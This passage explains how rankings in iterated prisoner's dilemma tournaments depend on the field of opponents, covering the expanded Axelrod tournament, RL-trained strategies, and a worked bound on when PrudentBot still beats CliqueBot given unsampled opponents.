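The average cooperation rate fell to 63% in the full tournament, which added the library's other 209 strategies for a total of 272. Borufsen's entry did best among the originals, finishing 16th. Vincent Knight, who worked on *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, wrote that generalising from Axelrod's tournament "is a mistake".

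The larger field isn't a neutral standard either. Researchers had used machine learning to train 11 of the 15 strategies that finished ahead of Borufsen's. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes training such strategies against more than 170 opponents from the same library, so the trained strategies were well prepared for much of the field they later faced. The ranking also depended on the rules. When each move had a 5% chance of being reversed, the best of Axelrod's original entries came third.

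Collecting more programs from the same source doesn't correct this kind of bias. An author can instead calculate how different the real opponents would have to be before another program became the better choice. Suppose a sample puts *f* + *p* − *k* at 0.4, but a share λ of the real opponents come from a group that the sample missed. If everyone in that group submits the same CliqueBot, PrudentBot still earns more than that CliqueBot as long as

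0.4(1 − λ) > λ

which holds if λ is below about 29%. In the worst case, the missing programs all cooperate with CliqueBot and defect against PrudentBot. CliqueBot then earns 3 from each of them and PrudentBot earns 1, so the limit falls to about 17%. The Good–Turing estimate of unseen kinds can serve as a rough guide to λ. For the 2013 field it was 10% with the broad grouping, which is below both limits, but 67% when each complicated design counted as its own kind.
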